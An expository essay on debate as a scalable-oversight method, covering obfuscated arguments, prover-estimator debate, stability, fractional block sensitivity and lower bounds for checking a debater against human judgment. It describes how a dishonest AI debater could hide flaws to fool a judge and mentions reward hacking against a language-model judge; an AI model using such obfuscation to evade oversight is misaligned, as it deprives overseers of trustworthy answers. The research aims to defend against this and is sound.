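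Even if few arguments are obfuscated to begin with, training could make them more common without Alice planning to deceive anyone. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer can't find them, and most likely the author can't either. If code like this wins debates because Bob can't name a bug, training will reward Alice for writing more of it. Measuring how often obfuscated arguments appear before training would therefore underestimate the problem.

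Experiments haven't settled how common the problem is. Irving replied to Barnes that later studies of scalable oversight had been too underpowered in various ways to detect it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports a more encouraging result from training language models on mathematics tasks, with another language model as the judge. When a single model trained directly on the judge's scores, its accuracy soon peaked and then fell while the scores kept rising. Training by debate could reduce this effect. Obfuscation evidently didn't ruin the training signal there, but the result doesn't show whether debates with wrong verdicts involved flaws that neither side could find.

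A direct test would need questions on which debaters can actually obfuscate. Jacob Pfau, another participant in the discussion, suggested asking whether a textbook uses one particular theorem to prove another. The debaters see the textbook's proof, but the judge doesn't. A dishonest debater can then present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use. Barnes would also like to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and to require very high reliability. Studies that only look for a statistically significant gain over a baseline need many examples, so they tend to use cheap, shallow ones.

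The claim that obfuscated arguments are rare has no definite meaning until we specify which questions the debaters face and how they were trained. A proof could show that obfuscation is impossible for some precisely defined class of problems, but we would still need experiments to find out whether contracts, code reviews or medical questions belong to that class.

### Perhaps a protocol can tell them apart

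Barnes's second hope is for a protocol that can identify when an argument follows the debaters' own understanding, so that they could quickly tell which part contained a flaw if there were one. The proof that a primality test works is such an argument, because debaters who know some number theory can quickly judge whether a proposed lemma is right. An argument that RSA-2048 has no factor in any of ten ranges is not, because the debaters couldn't quickly tell which range contained a factor if one did. With this protocol, a judge could trust even long and fragile arguments that follow the debaters' understanding.

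One reader of *Debate update* suggested holding another debate about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated. But an expert's suspicions can be hard to justify. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that an approach is needlessly messy. That feeling comes from experience and doesn't break down into steps that a layperson can check.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes testing Alice on a problem whose answer Bob already knows. For example, Bob multiplies two large primes he has chosen and asks a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If she says it doesn't and he knows it does, he can lead the debate straight to her mistake. This works in general only if Bob can create problems with hidden solutions that Alice can't distinguish from the problems in real debates.

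A small change in the type of question can determine whether Bob can plant a solution. Suppose the task is to find an input that, combined with a given string, makes a cryptographic hash function output all zeros. Bob can't plant a solution, because finding even one string with a matching input is infeasible for him too. But if the target output may vary, he can choose the string and the input first and use the resulting output as the target.

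A reader pointed out that Alice can also answer that she doesn't know. Her ignorance would count against her only if Bob's problem were about as hard as the one in the debate, and according to the reply, nobody knew how to formalize this kind of similarity usefully. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* therefore leaves open which class of problems the method can handle.

Prover-estimator debate doesn't fulfill the second hope. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments when the decomposition is unstable, so it rejects both. Its usefulness therefore depends on honest debaters having stable arguments, which is part of the first hope. Li and colleagues' lower bound also rules out many improvements to protocols that can learn about human judgment only by asking questions. They suggest that a better protocol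 might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or the limits on what Alice can compute.

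## Prover-estimator debate: probabilities in place of finding the flaw

When Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, Bob may know that one of them is false without knowing which. In recursive debate this doesn't help him, because he has to pick the false one. In prover-estimator debate, Bob is the estimator and can give each subclaim a 10 percent chance of being false. Alice, the prover, then chooses where the debate continues, and she gains only if she can predict whether his probabilities are too high or too low. If she can't find the flaw either, she has no basis for that prediction.

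Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol in June 2025. Their main theorem contained an error, and in July 2026 they issued a corrected version that redefines stability, the condition that limits how much errors in the subclaims can affect the main claim.

### A debate about a drug

Suppose 60 studies have tested a drug, and 40 of them support it. Alice and Bob have agreed that the drug works if more than half of the studies are sound and support it. Alice says it works, and Bob states a probability that she is right. The protocol draws "yes" with that probability and "no" otherwise, and Alice gets a small bonus if the draw is "yes".

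The first round then has four steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the drug is too low, too high or about right. She splits her claim into 60 subclaims, one for each study.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. These have to cover combinations, such as how likely two studies are to be flawed together.
3. The protocol draws 60 answers from Bob's probabilities and applies the majority rule. On average, this gives the probability for the drug that follows from what Bob says about the studies. If it differs from his earlier probability in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference times the stake for the round. If it differs in the other direction, she loses that amount. If she said "about right", she gains and loses nothing.
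4. Alice picks one study. It becomes the subject of the next round, and Bob's probability for it carries over.

None of these steps requires a person. In the last round, a human judges the single remaining claim, and that answer replaces the random draw. The stake grows each round, so this final comparison with human judgment counts the most. The game is zero-sum between Alice and Bob.

### Stability and provability

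Bob might try to hide a large error about the drug by spreading it over many small errors about the studies. Stability limits how large an error he can hide this way.

A step of the argument is ρ-stable if, whenever random errors make each subclaim's answer wrong with probability at most ε, the resulting answer to the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρε. This must hold for every ε and every joint distribution of the errors.

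In the drug example, the majority disappears only if at least ten of the 40 supporting studies, a sixth of all 60, are wrong. If each study is wrong with probability 5 percent, two of the 40 are wrong on average. Ten or more can be wrong at most 20 percent of the time, since otherwise the average would be above two. The conclusion is therefore at most four times as likely to be wrong as any one study. Bob can reach this limit by claiming an 80 percent chance that all 40 are right and a 20 percent chance that a random ten are wrong. So ρ is exactly 4, which is the share of studies in favor (2/3) divided by the share that must flip (1/6).

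A wider margin gives a smaller ρ. If all 60 studies support the drug, ρ is 2. If only 31 do, a single flawed study changes the result, and ρ is 31. (This number is the fractional block sensitivity of the step.)

The theorem also assumes provability, meaning that Alice can correctly answer every subclaim in her decomposition, including those not followed up in the debate. Stability would mean little without this assumption, as Irving explains in a comment under his and Brown-Cohen's post about the protocol. Extending the questions to numbers other than 0 and 1, as Shamir did in proving IP = PSPACE, would always produce plenty of redundant evidence, but Alice may have no way to evaluate it.

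### What an honest Alice earns

Suppose the drug works, but Bob says there is only a 30 percent chance that it does. His probability is 70 points too low, and Alice says so. If he then tells the truth about the studies, the draws produce a majority every time, and she gains 0.7 times the stake for this round.

To avoid this loss, Bob must give the studies probabilities that make the majority fail 70 percent of the time. Because the step is 4-stable, he must then be off by at least 17.5 percentage points on some study. Alice knows the right answer for each study, so she picks the study where he is furthest off. If a human judges it next, she gains at least 0.175 times the stake for the last round. With a stake four times as large as before, this equals the loss he avoided. Splitting the error between the two rounds doesn't help Bob either.

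The same calculation works for any number of rounds. In each round, Bob can reduce his error by at most a factor of ρ, while the stake grows by a factor of ρ. If the last round has a stake of 1 and the argument has depth d, the first round has a stake of ρ^(−d). An honest Alice therefore earns at least ρ^(−d) times Bob's initial error. If his initial probability is correct, she earns the opening bonus of ρ^(−(d+1)) instead. In every case, her expected payoff is at least ρ^(−(d+1)), however much computing power Bob has. For ρ = 4 and a depth of 6, this is 1/16,384.

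This is the completeness guarantee, and it needs both assumptions. Alice may not know which study to pick without provability, and Bob's error can become too small to matter before a human sees it if stability fails. In either case, Alice may get too little reward for a correct, honest answer.

Soundness doesn't depend on either assumption. Alice gains nothing from arguing for a false claim however she splits it, even if nobody can answer the subclaims and her conclusion depends on every one of them. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. If an honest argument doesn't meet the conditions, the developer loses a correct answer, but the protocol still doesn't reward false ones.

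### Why lying doesn't pay

In the factoring example, Bob can defend himself without finding the flaw. As before, Alice claims that 999,981,999,937 is prime and splits the possible factors into ten ranges. Bob runs a primality test and gives her claim a probability of 0. He then says that exactly one of the ten ranges contains the smaller factor and that each is equally likely to contain it, so he gives each subclaim "this range has no factor" a probability of 90 percent.

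These probabilities are consistent with the 0 he started with, because every draw from them makes one of the ten subclaims false. If he had treated the subclaims as independent, all ten would have been true in about 35 percent of draws, and Alice could have exploited the contradiction. So Bob's probabilities have to cover combinations of subclaims.

Alice now picks a range and says that 90 percent is too low. Assume that neither of them can factor such numbers, and that the smaller factor is equally likely to lie in any of the ranges. Nine times out of ten she is right and gains 0.1, and one time in ten she is wrong and loses 0.9, so her average gain is zero. The same is true if she says that 90 percent is too high. When she splits the chosen range into ten, Bob gives each part 99 percent, and after six splits he gives the last claim 99.9999 percent. A human checks that claim, and Alice's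 average gain is still zero.

An Alice who could factor would do much better. She would pick the range that contains the factor, say that 90 percent is too high, and gain 0.9. Bob's probabilities therefore only need to look right to the Alice he faces.

The proof makes this precise using outcome indistinguishability, a notion Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2021. The definition covers every test that a small circuit can run with the help of Alice's own strategy. Each test takes a question, Bob's probabilities and a set of answers, and outputs a score. Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth if, averaged over the questions, no test scores the true answers much differently from answers drawn from his probabilities. Any reliable way for Alice to exploit Bob's errors would itself provide a test that distinguishes the true answers from the drawn ones. So when his probabilities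 pass every test, she gains almost nothing from the consistency checks or the final comparison. Nearly all her reward then comes from the opening bonus, which she receives about as often as her answer is right.

The averaging weakens the guarantee. If Alice knows the factors of a very small share of the numbers, she may beat Bob on those without changing the average much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee therefore covers how often Alice is right over a distribution of questions, but not whether she is right on any particular one.

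### A Bob that exists but may be hard to find

To pass all these tests, Bob needs suitable probabilities for every question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that he can build them through online gradient descent, a procedure that makes a series of small corrections.

The construction starts with a Bob who treats every combination of answers as equally likely, then searches for a test that distinguishes his probabilities from the truth. If there is one, it shifts his probabilities slightly to make that test less successful, and searches again. For example, if Alice gains by choosing the range that contains the factor, the test can use her choice, and the correction makes Bob less confident about whichever range she would choose. Because Bob can query her strategy, she reveals what she knows if she exploits it. A standard theorem about gradient descent limits the number of corrections, and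 the construction is complete when no test succeeds any more.

Nobody can run this procedure at a realistic size. Checking whether a test succeeds requires comparing Bob's probabilities with the true answers to the subclaims, and computing those answers for all the questions takes exponential time. But the finished Bob needs only the list of corrections, not the true answers, and he can apply each correction with a few queries to Alice's strategy and some arithmetic. Since the list is short, a small circuit for Bob exists, although the proof gives no feasible way to find it.

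The claim that Bob needs only somewhat more computation than Alice applies to the finished circuit and leaves out the search for it, which in practice would be done by training. Pfau suggested in the discussion that someone might find the mere existence of such circuits too weak to be relevant in practice. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports a first experiment with small language models, in which training led to degenerate strategies.

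Another reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the model gives both debaters access to the same heuristics, as when they are copies of one AI system. If Bob can also see Alice's reasoning or her context, Irving expects that she can't hide things from him. He doesn't expect this to hold if Alice is a much stronger model or a very different one. The proof lets Bob's circuit query Alice's strategy at every gate, and it is a modeling assumption that a real Bob would have that kind of access to what Alice knows.

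### How large Bob has to be

Theorem 6.1 puts a number on Bob's circuit. For every strategy of Alice's and every η > 0, there is a Bob with a circuit of size

O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²)

against whom Alice's average payoff is at most ρ^(−(d+1)) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus η. Here q is the number of subclaims per split, d is the depth and n is the length of the question. The exponential factor appears because Bob needs a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of answers.

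Bob needs a very small η to be useful, though the formula seems to leave η free. An Alice who lies on 1 percent of questions loses only 1 percent of a bonus that is already as small as ρ^(−(d+1)). If η is larger than that loss, she might still gain by lying. Theorem 6.2, which shows that Alice answers nearly all questions correctly at equilibrium, therefore sets η to a small multiple of ρ^(−(d+1)). The 1/η² in the circuit size then becomes a factor of ρ^(2d+2).

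The alternative is a full search, which checks all q^d claims at the bottom of the argument. Dividing q^d by ρ^(2d+2) gives (q/ρ²)^d / ρ². So for a fixed width q and growing depth, Bob's circuit is smaller than the full search only if ρ is less than the square root of q. With 60 subclaims at every split, ρ must be below about 7.7. At a depth of 6, the full search covers about 47 billion claims, while the factor ρ^(2d+2) is about 270 million if ρ is 4 and more than 4 trillion if ρ is 8.

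The other factors matter much more. For q = 60, the factor 2^(3q) is about 1.5 × 10⁵⁴. If we take the formula literally, with a leading constant of 1, Bob's circuit becomes smaller than the full search only at a depth of about 100, where the argument has roughly 10¹⁷⁸ claims at its lowest level. Splitting each claim into seven subclaims instead of 60 reduces the factor to about two million, but ρ then has to stay below 2.6. A unanimous vote of seven meets this condition, with a ρ of 1.75.

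So the theorem shows that the computation Bob needs can grow more slowly with depth than a full search would require. It doesn't show that he needs less computation than a full search for any argument short enough for people to write down. The bound may be far above what Bob actually needs, because it is an upper limit that allows for the worst possible Alice. For problems of the same kind, a later protocol by Li and colleagues replaces ρ^(2d+2) with about ρ^d.

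### The correction of July 2026

The first preprint defined stability through conditional probabilities. Bob gave a probability for the second study given the answer drawn for the first, then one for the third given the first two answers, and so on. A step was stable if changing each of these probabilities by less than ε changed the probability of the conclusion by less than ρε. The corrected version uses marginal probabilities, which are the overall chances that each subclaim is true, whatever the answers to the others.

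| | June 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities in the definition | Conditional | Marginal |
| Values of ρ | Below 1 (1/2 in the main theorem) | Any, at a cost that grows with ρ |
| Size of Bob's circuit | q · 2^(2q) · n · d² / η² | q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η² |
| Growth for fixed q, with η small enough for Theorem 6.2 | n³ · d² | ρ^(2d+2) · n · d² |

In the preprint, errors had to shrink from one level to the next, since with ρ = 1/2 the main claim could be off by at most half as much as its subclaims. The new version lets errors grow but requires more computation from Bob. The preprint also chose the width and depth so that an honest Alice's reward was about 1/n, and it compared Bob's computation with the length of the full argument, n^c. By the same substitution as before, Bob's computation was about n³, so even the original theorem guaranteed a reduction only for arguments much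 longer than n³.

The change of definition matters most for arguments that rest on independent evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving wrote in 2025 that an argument has a stable version whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support each claim that a human would judge. They construct the stable version by taking a majority vote over the evidence for each claim, an idea that goes back to John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts.

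Suppose a conclusion needs ten facts, and 11 independent pieces of evidence support each fact. Under the old definition, Bob could shift each conditional probability by up to 5 points. Each piece of evidence could then be false with a probability of at most 5 percent, no matter how many earlier pieces in the draw were false. A fact fails only if at least six of its 11 pieces are false, so the chance that any of the ten facts fails is less than one in 10,000.

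Bob can tell a much better lie with marginal probabilities. He says there is about a 92 percent chance that one of the ten facts is false, along with six of the pieces of evidence for it, but that he can't say which fact or which pieces. By his account, each piece of evidence has only a 5 percent chance of being false. Bob is off by 5 points on each piece and by 92 points on the conclusion, so ρ is about 18. If the argument had only the ten facts, all of which must hold, ρ would be 10.

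Von Neumann's construction therefore doesn't produce stability in the new sense. Any step that needs ten separate facts has a ρ of at least 10, however strong the evidence for each, because Bob can always say that one of them fails without saying which. Independent evidence still helps if it bears directly on the main claim, as the studies do in the drug example. If any one of ten findings would establish a claim and all ten are true, ρ is only 1.

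Some of the claims from 2025 hold after the correction. Lying still brings no advantage even when the decomposition is unstable, the guarantee is still an average over questions, and Bob still doesn't have to find the flaw. But the class of arguments that an honest Alice can use has changed, and judging by the example with ten facts, it leaves out many arguments that looked safe under the first definition.

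### Correct arguments that the protocol rejects

In a conjunctive argument, such as a mathematical proof, every part must hold. Barnes objected that the first version ruled out all such arguments because it didn't allow errors to accumulate at all. Under the new definition, a conjunctive argument with q parts has a ρ of q. The protocol can handle it in principle, but Bob's circuit then grows as q^(2d+2), which is more than the square of the computation needed to check everything.

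With the stakes set for a smaller ρ, an honest Alice with such an argument earns hardly anything. Suppose she defends a number that is prime by splitting the possible factors into ranges six times, and Bob falsely says that the number is composite. He can use the same probabilities as before, 90 percent for each range, then 99 percent, and so on. Alice gains nothing from the consistency checks, and only one millionth of the final stake when a human confirms that the last number isn't a factor. If the developer had set the stakes for ρ = 4, an honest Alice with a stable argument would have earned at least 1/16,384, about 60 times as much. A lying Alice in the same debate earns nothing on average, and a difference of one millionth would be very hard to notice in training.

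One reply is that we don't need debate for mathematical proofs, because a proof checker can verify them step by step. This works for arguments we can write in a formal language. Li and colleagues add that we should distrust an argument that both depends on every detail and relies on fuzzy human judgment at each step.

Neither reply covers the contract in which every passage has to be right, or a program in which no function should leak passwords. A proof checker could help with the program if someone defined exactly what counts as a leak, but "fair to the tenant" has no formal definition. A developer could ask an easier question, such as whether at least 95 percent of the passages are fair. That question can have a stable argument, but the tenant wants to know whether all of them are fair.

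Many arguments are also robust except at a few delicate points. UK AISI gives the example of a debater who first spells out what a vague question means and then presents several pieces of evidence. If the interpretation is wrong, the evidence doesn't matter. The theorems assume that everyone, including Bob, knows these points, which UK AISI considers unrealistic for debates in natural language. Its researchers suspect that accidental mistakes at these points do less damage than deliberate ones, and they would like a theorem that requires less stability when the debaters only have to avoid deliberate mistakes.

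Barnes concluded that the protocol doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano had used to introduce obfuscated arguments. She found the paper's title, with its claim to avoid obfuscation, a bit misleading and expected the next version to change it, but the corrected version has the same title.

In her view, the important quantity is how quickly a debate produces evidence about which side is dishonest. That depends on both an argument's length and its stability, and one can often be traded for the other. For example, an honest debater could support a claim with more lines of evidence, which makes each split wider but lowers ρ. Under the new bound, this trade has a large drawback, since each further subclaim multiplies the limit on Bob's circuit by more than eight.

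UK AISI also asks whether the theorem requires too much of Alice. The theorem guarantees correct answers when stable, provable arguments exist, but gives no useful guarantee about her answers when they don't. A weaker guarantee might be that Alice is honest, in the sense that she at least gives her best guess. As a starting point, UK AISI proposes calling a computation honest if no small circuit with access to the debaters' abilities can tell its correct runs from its incorrect ones much better than chance. An honest Alice could then be wrong, but only in ways that nobody with her abilities would notice. It is an open question whether such a definition would reduce the stability required.

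### Open questions about Bob's cost

Bob's circuit size is a product of several factors, and UK AISI asks whether anyone can remove one of them or prove that the bound is tight. The question is well-posed for a fixed protocol and a fixed set of tests. The factor 2^(3q) is the obvious one to try to remove because it rules out the wide splits that make votes and averages stable. On a page written before the correction, UK AISI attributes a factor of 2^q to the use of conditional probabilities in the definition of stability. The new definition avoids them, but the bound has gained a factor of 2^q, so changing the definition wasn't enough to lower the bound.

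Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether there are lower bounds on the size of the circuit Bob needs when the stability parameters stay constant as the problem grows. They suggest looking for such bounds in an oracle model or in fine-grained complexity, which studies the exact exponents in running times by assuming that certain problems are hard. A fine-grained lower bound would depend on such an assumption, but a proof in an oracle model might not need one.

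A separate problem is that the search for Bob's circuit takes exponential time. UK AISI thinks this is probably unavoidable and asks for a proof or a counterexample. It also asks for natural assumptions under which a polynomial-time search would work. This second request isn't well-posed until someone proposes the assumptions, and a theorem that used them would apply to real debaters only if the assumptions held for trained models.

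The completeness proof also has a demanding requirement for Alice: she must see accurately how far off each of Bob's probabilities is, so that she can choose the worst one. UK AISI would like to relax this requirement. It would also like protocols that work when Bob has no more computing power than Alice, and protocols that restore the counterarguments of the original debate proposal. In prover-estimator debate, Bob only gives probabilities, so if he has a short proof that Alice is wrong, such as the primality test in the factoring example, he can use it to set those probabilities but cannot present it.

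Some researchers would prefer to replace debate with systems that reason about probabilities directly, such as the one Yoshua Bengio and colleagues outlined in 2025. These Bayesian systems start with a probability for each hypothesis and update it as evidence comes in. UK AISI asks whether results like those for prover-estimator debate hold for them. An exact version is unlikely, because computing the updated probabilities can take exponential time even for a network of modest size. UK AISI suggests requiring only that the system's probabilities be indistinguishable from the exact ones, which is what Brown-Cohen and colleagues require of Bob. To make this a well-posed question, someone would have to specify which tests the probabilities must pass and how much computation the system may use.

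## How sensitive an argument may be: a worst-case protocol and a matching lower bound

In prover-estimator debate, Bob needs probabilities that Alice can't exploit, and nobody knows a feasible way to compute them. The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 gives him an easier job. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and answers all of them, as in recursive debate, and Bob picks one at random without needing to know which answers are false. If many answers must be false whenever her claim is, he has a fair chance of picking a false one. If a single false answer could be enough to support a false claim, he can have the split thrown out.

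### Fractional block sensitivity

Suppose Alice cites 99 papers and says that 66 of them are sound and support her claim. Under the agreed rule, the claim holds if at least 50 are sound and support it. A set of papers is sensitive if reversing her answers on exactly those papers reverses the conclusion. Any 17 of the 66 supporting papers form a sensitive set, because reversing her answers on them leaves only 49 supporting papers.

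Fractional block sensitivity measures how many sensitive sets fit into a step without overlapping, when we may also use fractions of a set. We give each sensitive set S a weight w(S) of at least 0. For each subclaim, the weights of the sets that contain it may add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity, fbs for short, is the largest total weight we can reach:

fbs = max Σ w(S), where for every subclaim i, the w(S) of all sets S containing i add up to at most 1.

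Block sensitivity allows only whole sets, so three sets of 17 fit among the 66 supporting papers, with 15 left over. The fractional version lets us spread weight evenly over all the sets of 17 until every supporting paper is fully used, which gives a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. Kulkarni and Tal (2013), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, credit the fractional version to Avishay Tal and, independently, to Justin Gilmer, Michael Saks and Srikanth Srinivasan.

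We can also reach this number from above by putting weights on the subclaims instead of the sets. Each subclaim i gets a weight tᵢ of at least 0, every sensitive set must contain a total weight of at least 1, and we make the overall total as small as possible:

fbs = min Σ tᵢ, where for every sensitive set S, the tᵢ of all subclaims i in S add up to at least 1.

A weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 papers gives every set of 17 a weight of exactly 1, and the total is again 66/17. The two formulas are dual linear programs, so their values always agree. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes them as a fractional packing of the sensitive sets and a fractional way of hitting them all. Bob will need a packing to prove that a step is too sensitive, and the weights t to decide where to look.

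| Rule | Alice's answers | Smallest sensitive sets | fbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All q subclaims must hold | All true | Any one subclaim | q |
| All q subclaims must hold | One false | The false one | 1 |
| Majority of 99 | 50 in support | Any one of the 50 | 50 |
| Majority of 99 | 66 in support | Any 17 of the 66 | 3.9 |
| Majority of 99 | 99 in support | Any 50 | 1.98 |

An AND, which requires all q subclaims to hold, has the largest possible value when Alice says they are all true, because each subclaim is a sensitive set by itself and so needs a weight of 1. The same is true of each of the 50 supporting papers when only 50 of the 99 are in favor.

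The second row shows that the value depends on Alice's answers as well as on the rule. If she claims that a contract is unfair because of clause 12, only her answer about clause 12 matters, so Bob can check just that one. If she claims that all 1,000 clauses are fair, the value is 1,000.

### Why it equals the stability bound

A step is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each answer is wrong with probability at most ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the smallest such ρ is the step's fractional block sensitivity (fbs), evaluated at the true answers.

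For any random pattern of errors, let P(S) be the probability that the wrong answers are exactly those in S. The conclusion is wrong when S is sensitive, so the probability of a wrong conclusion is the sum of P(S) over the sensitive sets. Each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, so the values P(S)/ε are valid weights in the packing and their total is at most fbs. The conclusion is therefore wrong with probability at most ε · fbs.

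No smaller ρ works, because we can turn the best packing into a pattern of errors. If the packing's weights w(S) sum to R, we pick one set S with probability w(S)/R and make exactly the answers in S wrong. Each answer is then wrong with probability at most 1/R, but the conclusion is always wrong.

So the new protocol covers the same arguments as prover-estimator debate and has the same trouble with conjunctive ones.

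### One round

Before the debate, the parties fix the number of subclaims q, the depth d, the limit ρ, and the rule that turns answers to subclaims into an answer to the main claim. The rule can refuse a split if people couldn't easily see that it is valid. Alice gives her answer to the question, and each round then has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and answers each one. If her answers don't lead to the answer she is defending, she loses.
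2. Bob computes the fbs of the split at her answers. If it is above ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/(t₁ + … + t_q), and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round.

After d rounds, a human answers the remaining question, and Alice wins if her answer is the same.

If Bob claims that a split is too sensitive, he has to prove it to the judge, and he can do so with a packing. In the case of 50 papers out of 99, he lists the 50 papers and points out that striking any one of them leaves 49. Each gets a weight of 1, for a total of 50. In general, he needs to list at most q sets, because a linear program with q constraints always has an optimal solution with at most q nonzero weights. The judge applies the rule once for each set and adds up the weights.

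Alice must give all her answers before Bob picks, and she must not be able to predict his choice. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) illustrates why predictability matters, in a setting where a single prover writes a proof about the majority of Q oracle answers. If the checking procedure is public and uses no randomness, it must query a fixed share of the Q answers, even when the majority is wide, unless its public parameters are about as long as the input. A small sample is enough when a secret key hides which answers the procedure will check.

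### How often Bob catches a lie

Suppose Alice is defending a false answer and her split has passed the checks. Let S be the set of subclaims she has answered wrongly. Reversing her answers on S gives the true answers, which lead to the opposite conclusion, so S is a sensitive set. The weights t add up to at least 1 on S and to at most ρ overall, so Bob picks a subclaim in S with probability at least 1/ρ.

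If he does, Alice is again defending a false answer, and the same argument applies to the next round, however she splits the claim. After d rounds, the probability is at least 1/ρ^d that she either has already lost or is defending a false answer in front of a human (Theorem 4.2 of the paper). An honest Alice whose splits stay within the limit always wins, because every answer Bob could pick is true.

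With ρ = 4, d = 3 and q = 99, which fits the example with 66 supporting papers at every level, the full argument has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/64 in each debate. If we run the debate 293 times, which takes 293 human answers, and reject Alice's answer as soon as she loses once, a false answer survives with probability at most (63/64)²⁹³, just under 1 percent. With five levels instead of three, the argument has 9.5 billion claims at the bottom, and 4,714 debates are enough to keep that probability under 1 percent.

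This guarantee holds for each question, while the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average across questions. Bob also plays the same way against every Alice, so honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob needs a strategy fitted to the Alice he faces.

The factor ρ^d still grows exponentially with the depth d, and at ten levels it is about a million. For some arguments, the protocol brings no improvement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the natural way to split the check of a long computation, in which a stretch of steps is correct if both of its halves are. This is an AND of two subclaims, so its fbs is 2, the same as its width. For a program with 2²⁰ steps, Bob's chance of catching an error is 1 in 2²⁰, no better than if he checked one step at random.

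The protocol doesn't help with the factoring example either, because each split into ten ranges has an fbs of 10. If the limit is 4, Alice loses at once, even if the number is prime. If the limit is 10, Bob again has to pick ranges at random. So the protocol makes Alice use arguments in which flaws can't be isolated, but it doesn't make an isolated flaw any easier to find.

An honest debater must be very accurate to win all 293 debates. If she is wrong about 1 percent of the claims that reach a human, she succeeds only about 5 percent of the time. The judge could allow a few losses, but a careful liar may lose only 1.6 percent of debates, and distinguishing that rate from the honest debater's 1 percent takes thousands of debates. Individual training rewards don't require this certainty, because lying lowers the average reward even if each question gets a single debate.

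### The cost of finding the weights

Li and colleagues describe Bob's strategy as efficiently computable. This is clear if q is a small constant, but the linear program has a constraint for every sensitive set, and 99 subclaims have about 6 × 10²⁹ subsets. We can ignore any sensitive set that contains a smaller sensitive set, but with 66 supporting papers this still leaves about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ sets of 17.

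For a vote, symmetry gives the fbs without a search. If k subclaims are in favor and the claim needs m of them, overturning the claim takes k − m + 1 reversals. Each supporting subclaim gets a weight of 1/(k − m + 1), so the fbs is k/(k − m + 1). For k = 66 and m = 50, this is 66/17.

Unless P equals NP, Bob has no such shortcut that is fast for every rule. If the rule can be any logical formula, just finding out whether a sensitive set exists means finding out whether some other answers would change the formula's value, which is as hard as any problem in NP. But the parties choose the rule before the debate, and a developer can restrict it to votes and other rules whose weights are known. The weights don't have to be optimal, as long as they put at least 1 on every sensitive set and add up to at most ρ.

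For wide votes, this is a large improvement on the theorem about prover-estimator debate. With 60 subclaims per split, that theorem's limit on Bob's circuit includes a factor of about 10⁵⁴. In the worst-case protocol, Bob applies a formula and picks one of the supporting subclaims at random.

### A lower bound for each argument

The protocol needs on the order of ρ^d debates to catch a lie reliably. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on the same argument if it treats human judgment as a black box.

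The judge and an honest Bob become a single party, the checker, whose task is made as easy as possible. The checker sees the whole tree of subclaims at once, including the branches that an actual debate would skip. It can question Alice for as long as it likes and choose each query to the human oracle in light of earlier answers. Its only limit is that it can make at most m of these queries.

Query complexity calls this kind of task certification. As *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (Kayal, Laplante and colleagues, 2026) defines it, everyone knows a string z, and an algorithm can look up bits of an unknown string x. It must accept if x equals z and reject if a given function has different values on x and z. In all other cases, either verdict is fine. In a debate, z is the list of answers Alice claims a human would give, and x is the list the human would really give. Up to a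 constant factor, fbs is the number of bits a randomized algorithm must look up for the hardest z. The theorem for debate also lets the checker talk to Alice.

Suppose the human's answers make Alice's claim true, and every split in the tree has an fbs of at least ρ at those answers. Then, by the theorem, there is another set of human answers that makes the claim false but changes the checker's chance of accepting by at most m/ρ^d.

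To find this other human, we first write down the probability that the checker asks each question at the bottom of the tree when facing the original human. These probabilities add up to at most m. We then draw a random sensitive set of bottom questions, starting at the root. There we draw a sensitive set of subclaims, with probabilities proportional to the weights in the best packing, so each subclaim is included with probability at most 1/ρ. We repeat this within each chosen subclaim until we reach the bottom. Reversing the answers to the resulting set of questions reverses the conclusion, and each bottom question is in that set with probability at most 1/ρ^d.

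On average, then, the checker asks at most m/ρ^d of the questions in the random set. At least one set meets this bound, and the other human's answers differ from the original human's on exactly that set. Alice talks to the checker as if it were facing the original human. Until the checker asks one of the changed questions, it sees the same thing with either human.

This extends the earlier example of two experts who disagree about question 417, where one answer was enough to change the verdict. The second human may now have to differ on thousands of answers, but these answers are spread so thinly over the tree that the checker probably misses them all.

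A checker that is right with probability 1 − δ about both humans needs at least (1 − 2δ)ρ^d queries. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and 99 percent reliability, the minimum is 63 queries, so the 293 debates are within a factor of five of that.

This lower bound applies to every argument separately, whereas many lower bounds show only that some hard case exists. That is why Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal. The bound assumes that the checker must also work for people who would have answered differently, because if we knew how one person would answer every question, we wouldn't need to ask.

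### Queries by people and queries by models

The bound counts Bob's and the judge's queries together, so it isn't a bound on human effort. In doubly-efficient debate, a human answers a single question, but Bob must first predict the human's answers to all 970,299 questions at the bottom of the tree. The bound is also consistent with the result that a judge can read as little as a logarithmic number of bits, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues count only what the judge reads and give the debaters unlimited computing power.

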